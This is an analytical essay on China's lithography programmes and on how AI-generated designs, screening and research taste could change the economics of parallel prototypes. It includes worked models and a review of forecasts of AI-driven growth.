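China does not seem to have published a total for its lithography spending. The clearest figure is Aishengna's registered capital of 7 billion yuan, but this is money that shareholders have promised to the company, and doesn't show how much it has spent. Other figures cover only recruitment. From 2019 the government offered experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and help buying a home. In March 2025 the Changchun institute advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers, and research grants of up to 4 million yuan.

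The state's main chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, is far larger. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion altogether. This money is for the whole chip industry, including factories, so it can't be compared directly with ASML's €6 billion for EUV. But a lithography programme with access to even a tenth of it, about $10 billion, would be well funded.

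In July 2022 the authorities announced corruption investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The fund had invested in some of the group's businesses. None of the three ran a lithography company, and the cases don't show how much money, if any, lithography programmes lost. Asia Times says only that corruption and inefficiency weakened parts of the effort.

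Parallel funding may make this sort of waste harder to detect. A government that backs four light sources expects most of them to fail, so a failed project doesn't by itself suggest that anyone misused the money. Secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect, because few outsiders can examine the work. The Manhattan Project had the same weakness, but its managers were trying to win a war, and laboratory tests would soon show whether the uranium was usable.

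State-funded developers also have a reason to announce results early. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to produce results and that publicising prototypes can attract funds. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China had claimed a 193-nanometre machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Both work in South Korea, whose chip industry competes with China's, but their warning fits the earlier history of EUV, when Cymer and its rivals announced high power from sources that ran only in bursts.

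### How much copying helps

China's programmes have had help that the original EUV developers lacked. Engineers in Shenzhen took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Reuters' sources said the EUV prototype also contains parts from Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it was not aware of this. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography components while a camera films each desk. They receive a bonus for each component they reassemble successfully.

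Former ASML engineers may have saved the most time. Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Signing bonuses of $700,000 each for 100 such engineers would cost $70 million, about 1% of what ASML spent developing EUV. If hiring them prevented even a year of work on failed approaches, it was probably a much better use of money than funding another light source.

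The immersion programme has also had foreign help. The Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese machine has projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Information, a technology news outlet, described the machines as mostly domestic, with some critical parts from Japan. If the lenses came from used ASML scanners, they would let China start testing sooner but could not support production for long, because every new machine would need the lenses from an old one. The builders of the Engineering Test Stand similarly began with temporary mirrors.

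Knowing that a design works removes much of the reason for parallel branches. A Chinese developer can copy the design that succeeded and skip the choices the industry faced in the 1990s and 2000s. In Loch and colleagues' model, where one of N designs is right, this is like starting with N = 1, so a single branch is enough.

The remaining difficulty is mostly in making the parts well, and a known design helps less with that. Zeiss's mirrors are no secret, but Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen machine lags behind ASML's largely because its builders have struggled to get comparable optics. Chinese toolmakers have done much better with machines that etch wafers or deposit thin layers on them, according to James. Those toolmakers had the same government and many of the same customers as the lithography developers, which suggests lithography is behind because its machines are harder to build,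 not only because of money.

China's experience is therefore only a partial test of whether parallel spending saves time. If Aishengna delivers 20 reliable scanners in 2027, outsiders would struggle to tell how much was due to copied designs, recruited engineers, foreign lenses, Huawei's coordination or the early competition between teams. The solid-state laser and the accelerator are better tests, since no chip factory yet uses either as its main EUV source and Chinese developers can't simply copy them. Even if one succeeds, it will bring Chinese EUV chips forward only if the mirrors are ready in time.

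## AI-generated designs and the number of prototypes worth building

A prototype costs money at three stages. Engineers first design it, including the calculations, simulations, drawings and control software. Suppliers and technicians then make and assemble the parts. Finally, engineers run the prototype on a test bench or in a factory and interpret the results.

AI mainly reduces the work of designing prototypes. Once software can design a droplet generator or a mirror mount with little human help, a hundred designs take people hardly more work than one. AI can also take over some of the analysis after a test. Building and testing are harder to speed up, because an EUV mirror takes months to make whoever designed it, and every extra prototype adds to the queue for test time. Robots might eventually speed up these steps too, but they would have to be built first.

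Nobody seems to have published how the cost of a lithography prototype divides among the stages of work, and the split must vary widely between parts. Design accounts for nearly all the cost of new control software for a wafer stage, while polishing and coating probably account for most of the cost of a projection mirror.

### The fighter example with cheaper prototypes

Nelson favoured parallel work when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system, so if AI lowers their cost, it should be worth building more of them. His fighter example suggests roughly how many more.

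An extra prototype helps the Air Force only if all the earlier designs are poor and the new one is good. For the nth prototype, the chance of this is 0.6^(n−1) × 0.4. In that case the Air Force saves $50 million and 30 months, or $80 million if each month is valued at $1 million. The nth prototype is therefore worth $32 million × 0.6^(n−1), which is $19.2 million for the second, $11.5 million for the third, $6.9 million for the fourth and $4.1 million for the fifth.

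At Nelson's price of $10 million each, three prototypes are worth building. If design accounts for half the price and AI makes design free, a prototype costs $5 million and a fourth becomes worthwhile. If AI and robots together cut the price to $1 million, the Air Force should build seven.

As the price of a prototype falls, the expected time drops from 46.5 months with three prototypes to 43.9 with four and 40.8 with seven. The expected cost drops from $90.8 million to $76.5 million and then to $58.4 million. Cutting the price of a prototype by 90% therefore saves more than a third of the money but only an eighth of the time.

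Each additional prototype is worth 40% less than the one before, so the price of a prototype has to fall by about another 40% to justify each one. Using AI to make design free would justify the fourth prototype only if design had been at least 31% of the original price.

A developer in a greater hurry gains even less time from free design. If each month is worth $10 million, the nth prototype is worth $140 million × 0.6^(n−1), and the Air Force should build six even at the old price. With free design, it should build a seventh, which brings completion forward by about 17 days.

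### Better designs, shorter rounds and more learning

AI might also change the other numbers in the example. The next table shows the best number of prototypes in each case. A month still counts as $1 million, and a prototype costs $10 million except in the two rows with a lower price.

| What AI changes | Prototypes worth building | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Time floor (months) |
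|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 40 |
| Price falls to $5 million | 4 | 76.5 | 43.9 | 40 |
| Price falls to $1 million | 7 | 58.4 | 40.8 | 40 |
| Chance of a good design rises from 40% to 70% | 2 | 74.5 | 42.7 | 40 |
| Simulation screens designs before building | 2 | 76.5 | 43.9 | 40 |
| Every stage takes half as long | 2 | 88.0 | 25.4 | 20 |
| Poor designs take half the extra money and time to finish | 1 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 40 |

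Better designs reduce the number of prototypes worth building, because the Air Force is less likely to need a spare. With a 70% chance of a good design, two prototypes cost less and finish almost four months sooner than three did before the designs improved.

Screening has a similar effect. Suppose a free simulation passes 80% of good designs but also 30% of poor ones. Out of 100 designs, 40 of them good, it passes 32 good ones and 18 poor ones, so 64% of the designs that pass are good. The chance that two screened designs are both poor is 0.36², or 13%, the same as for four unscreened designs. Even this fairly unreliable simulation makes each prototype as useful as two unscreened ones, but only because AI supplies plenty of designs to choose from.

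In the last row, AI helps engineers understand why a design is poor, so they can fix it more cheaply. The Air Force then builds only one prototype. The project takes slightly longer than with three, because the Air Force values saving $16 million more than saving two and a half months.

In this example, only shorter stages reduce the minimum project time. In a project with many rounds, learning more from each test also reduces it. Suppose the chipmaking tool that needs six one-year rounds, because each fault hides the next, spends four months of each round on design, five on building and three on testing. If AI makes design instant, each round takes eight months and the project takes four years. If better analysis also lets engineers find and fix two faults per round instead of one, the project needs only three rounds and takes two years.

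Neither saving comes from extra branches. The second is also less certain, because some faults stay hidden until engineers have fixed others. Cymer's focusing lenses overheated only after the laser became powerful enough. An AI analysing data from the weaker laser could have found that problem early only if its simulation included lens heating.

### Many designs with the same weakness

These calculations assume that each design succeeds or fails independently of the others, which may not be true of designs from a single AI model. Scherer warned that an organisation running many trials at once may favour certain broad approaches, and that the overlap would lower its average payoff. Copies of one model have more in common than the engineers in one company do. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could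 delay a technological singularity* that the copies' biases are highly correlated even if each copy is brilliant. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

The loss is easy to calculate if performance follows a normal distribution. Suppose each design's performance is the sum of a part that all the designs share and a part of its own. If the performances of any two designs have a correlation of ρ, the expected advantage of the best of n designs over the average is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent designs. Choosing the best design can't improve the shared part, because it is the same for every design.

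If design quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 independent designs is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A correlation of 0.75 between designs multiplies this advantage by the square root of 1 − 0.75, or 0.5, reducing it to 1.25. The best of six independent designs has an advantage of 1.27, so the best of 100 similar designs is on average about as good as the best of six independent ones, and the best of 1,000 similar designs is about as good as the best of twelve independent ones.

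When designs either pass or fail, a shared mistake can even raise the minimum expected time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a mistake by the AI makes all its fighters poor, and that otherwise each fighter has a 50% chance of being good. A single design still has a 40% chance of success, as in Nelson's example. But however many prototypes the Air Force builds, there is at least a 20% chance that they are all poor, so the expected time can't fall below 46 months. Three independent designs, each with a 40% chance of success, would already reduce it to 46.5 months.

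A developer can reduce this risk by using several AI models, or by telling each copy to start from a different physical principle. China's accelerator light source, for example, can't suffer from tin debris. Trammell expects that fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and letting models keep learning could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human one. For now, a developer who asks one model for a thousand light source designs will probably get many versions of a few ideas.

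### Using AI to choose what to test

When thousands of designs are available, a developer has to choose which to build. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model AI as a tool for making that choice. Their developer has a very large number of possible designs and estimates each one's chance of success using a method such as theory, intuition or an AI model. The developer then tests the designs in order, starting with the one most likely to succeed. A success is worth 1 and each test costs c.

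A developer who tests designs one at a time continues until one works or the next design's chance of success is below c. Testing them all at once means paying for every test, even if a design higher on the list works. The nth design is then worth testing only if its own chance of success, multiplied by the chance that all the designs above it fail, is at least c, so the parallel list is shorter.

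Better predictions raise the chance of success for designs near the top of the ranking and lower it for those further down. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this can increase or decrease the number of designs worth testing.

Suppose a test costs a tenth of the value of a success, and every design appears to have a 20% chance of succeeding. In a single parallel round, the developer should test four designs, which gives a 59% chance of at least one success. If AI then shows that half of the designs have a 35% chance and the other half only 5%, the developer should test only three, all from the better half, which raises the chance of at least one success to 73%.

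AI increases the number of prototypes worth building when no design previously seemed worth testing. If every design appears to have an 8% chance of success, none is worth testing at that price. But if AI can identify the quarter of them that have a 20% chance, four become worth testing.

Whether to test designs in parallel also depends on how long each test takes. Agrawal and colleagues compare two sensible arrangements, running slow tests in parallel and running fast tests in series. If each design has a 20% chance of working and each test costs a tenth of the product's value, series testing is better by their formulas unless the delay from one test reduces that value by more than about 41%.

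A developer who loses 5% of the remaining value every month loses 46% during a year-long test, which makes parallel testing better, but only 14% during a three-month test, which makes testing in series better. AI that only produces better designs doesn't shorten tests, but it makes each one more likely to succeed, which gives developers a reason to invest in faster tests. Agrawal and colleagues expect this incentive to lead some fields towards "self-driving" laboratories, where AI picks an experiment, a robot performs it, and AI uses the result to pick the next.

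They think developers could also get stuck with slow parallel tests, because changing the whole system requires large investments and coordination. Without much more testing capacity, the gains from AI may not appear at all. This is a particular concern for lithography, where new test lines take years to build and a self-driving laboratory would have to make precision mirrors as well as mix chemicals.

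The model also starts with a fixed set of possible designs, but the hardest faults in a new machine are often ones nobody has listed. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI's abilities as uneven across the stages of research. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a strong aid to design, but consider tools for generating research questions less clear-cut.

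### AI designs that people have built

Some AI-designed hardware has worked on the first attempt. In December 2025 the start-up Quilter announced that its software had laid out the two circuit boards of a small Linux computer, which hold 843 components in total. The computer started up the first time the engineers switched it on. Quilter said the layout took a week and required 38.5 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 428 hours by hand.

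But this was a fairly easy case. The software only decided where to put the parts and wires on the boards. The rules for a working board are well known, so software can check a design against most of them before anyone builds it. Engineers had only one design to build, and extra prototypes would have added almost nothing.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used AI in 2025 to find new shapes for underwater gliders, which travel long distances on little energy. They 3D-printed two gliders, one with two wings and one with four, and both glided more efficiently than a conventional torpedo shape. The physics of water flowing past a solid body is well understood, and printing a glider is cheap.

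Drug research gives a better idea of how many designs fail between generation and testing. In 2025 an MIT team used AI to generate more than 36 million possible antibiotics and screened them by computer. Chemists made 24 of the compounds, and seven killed bacteria selectively. In one part of the project, the team asked chemical suppliers whether they could make 80 promising candidates. The suppliers made only two, one of which was very effective against gonorrhoea bacteria.

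The AI generated about 1.5 million compounds for each one the chemists made. Doubling that number would probably have added little, because the team already had more promising designs than suppliers could make. Teaching the AI which compounds are easy to make would have helped more. The equivalent in lithography would be software that proposes only mirrors a supplier can polish and coat.

A compound that works in a dish is still far from being a medicine. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced drugs designed with generative AI. The company had a compound ready for further testing in early 2021, about 18 months after choosing a biological target, and made fewer than 80 compounds along the way. The drug then went through its first safety tests and a mid-stage trial with 71 patients, and the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received it on 9 September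 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

On that schedule, testing and approval will have taken about nine years, compared with 18 months for design. If AI had designed the compound in a day, patients would get it about 18 months sooner. Designing a thousand alternatives wouldn't shorten the trials, although one of them might replace rentosertib if it fails.

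A lithography developer doesn't need a regulator's approval, as a drug developer does, and can change the machine during testing. But chipmakers, like medicines regulators, want evidence that takes time to collect, such as how long a mirror lasts under full power. Engineers can sometimes speed up wear by running a part harder than normal, as long as it fails the same way it would in normal use.

### Growth forecasts and the returns to more researchers

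Some forecasters expect AI to speed up hardware research enormously. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson built a detailed model of this for the funder Open Philanthropy. It covers the period in which the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate, including those in hardware research, rises from 20% to 100%. In the model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks, and neither people nor AI can take these over.

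The available equipment limits what extra thinking can achieve. Davidson estimates that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times faster, though he calls the number a wild guess. He expects the economy as a whole to grow only about sixfold under the same conditions, so he assumes that a shortage of equipment holds back research much less than production.

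A hundredfold increase would have shortened ASML's 18 years of EUV development to about nine weeks, less time than it takes to make one mirror. The model covers all hardware research, including chip design, so its average could be right even if lithography is much slower. But if every better chip needed a better lithography machine, chips could improve no faster than the machines did.

Davidson also includes a penalty for parallel work, the exponent λ from the economists' growth models, which he sets to 0.7 by default.

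| Exponent | Progress with 10 times the effort | Progress with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.33 | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

With Davidson's default exponent of 0.7, cutting a project's time by 1% raises its cost by about 0.4%. This is considerably less than Graves's range of 1% to 2%, which reflects estimates by managers of real projects.

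Kannegieter (2023), in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, argues that the exponent should be much lower. A study the model cites for the exponent estimated it at 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning and mentioned another estimate of about 0.2. Kannegieter also expects competing companies and countries to duplicate much of each other's research. Under Davidson's best-guess settings, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. Both dates now look late, but the calculation shows how much the exponent affects the forecast.

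Readers of the review raised two good objections. First, if AI doubles a researcher's speed by writing their code, the penalty for adding parallel researchers arguably shouldn't apply, because nobody has added one. Second, AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them more like one very large researcher than many separate ones. But this sharing may also make their ideas more similar, and physical tests would take just as long even if both objections are right.

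Davidson was unsure whether research could absorb a sudden surge of money. He fitted the model to past data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Cumulative spending had recently been growing by only about 5% a year. The data therefore cover steady growth in research and give little information about what would happen if it grew 100-fold within a few years.

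### A ceiling on parallel research

Trammell goes further than choosing a lower exponent and rejects the idea that enough researchers could reach any speed. In his example of a factory that makes robots, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

He therefore caps useful research effort at the amount that current tools allow people and machines to do in parallel. These tools include software for coordinating teams of AI agents, and simulators accurate enough to replace some physical tests. In lithography, a simulator that could predict how a hose disturbs a wafer stage would raise the cap, because engineers could then test many stages without building a machine around each one.

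The ceiling can rise as technology improves, and Trammell describes three possibilities. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automated research may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

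Nobody knows which of these will happen. To find out, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. His example is making a small language model cheaper to train, which needs only computers. An experiment on light sources would be far more informative for chipmaking, but far slower and more expensive.

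### Growth from better experiments or more machines

Some forecasts of rapid progress depend less on the number of researchers. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. According to *TasteVal* (2026), once AI has fully automated coding in the group's model, the speed of progress depends heavily on how quickly the AI improves at "research taste", which includes skill at choosing experiments.

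*TasteVal* compares how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. It finds that each 4.6 points a model gains on a general index of AI capability improves its choices enough to match the effect of doubling the computing power available for experiments. The settings in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implied about 8 points per doubling. With the new estimate, better choice of experiments alone makes AI research accelerate in 88% of that model's simulations, up from 51%.

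If AI shows equally good taste in hardware, engineers would need fewer prototypes and fewer rounds. This would help a lithography developer more than having many new designs, because it is one of the changes that can lower the time floor. But the *TasteVal* experiments run on computers, so a model can practise on thousands of them. It would have far fewer results to learn from in lithography, where ASML built only six NXE:3100s.

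Forecasts of an "industrial explosion" rely on physical growth, in which robots build factories that make more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses government data on what industries buy from each other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It concludes that physical output would double about every year instead of every few decades.

Growth of this kind depends mainly on copying, which needs no parallel prototypes. As Trammell points out, an economy with twice as many workers and machines can do everything twice, but doing the same research twice is mostly worthless. ASML is currently short of machines that it knows how to build. Robots that could polish mirrors and assemble scanners might relieve that shortage even if developing the next type of machine still took ten years. They could also build more test lines, so that branches spent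 less time waiting.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses faster growth than this, including the case for an economy that doubles every week. It describes a path from human workers directed by AI, to robots that can reproduce themselves, to manufacturing that places individual atoms. The later steps need new technology as well as more factories, so they presumably depend on developers completing many rounds of testing very quickly. AI Frontiers' estimate doesn't seem to require this, so it is more modest, though still extraordinary.

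In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to affect the world more slowly. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology, will limit how quickly AI has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

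Their argument doesn't depend on a particular penalty for parallel work, but it implies that extra designs add little when checking is slow. A circuit board layout is easy to check, so AI can try many versions before anyone builds one. It is much harder to check whether an EUV machine will run reliably for years, and a chipmaker has to give up factory time to find out. TSMC gave up factory time to test immersion lithography because it wanted the machines.

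The lithography cases support this view only in part. Natcast lost its funding for political reasons, and China needed Huawei to bring isolated teams and factories together, so institutions can delay a project. But Cymer spent years on technical faults in its lasers and mirrors. AI that diagnosed those faults faster could have saved time without any change in how ASML and its customers worked.
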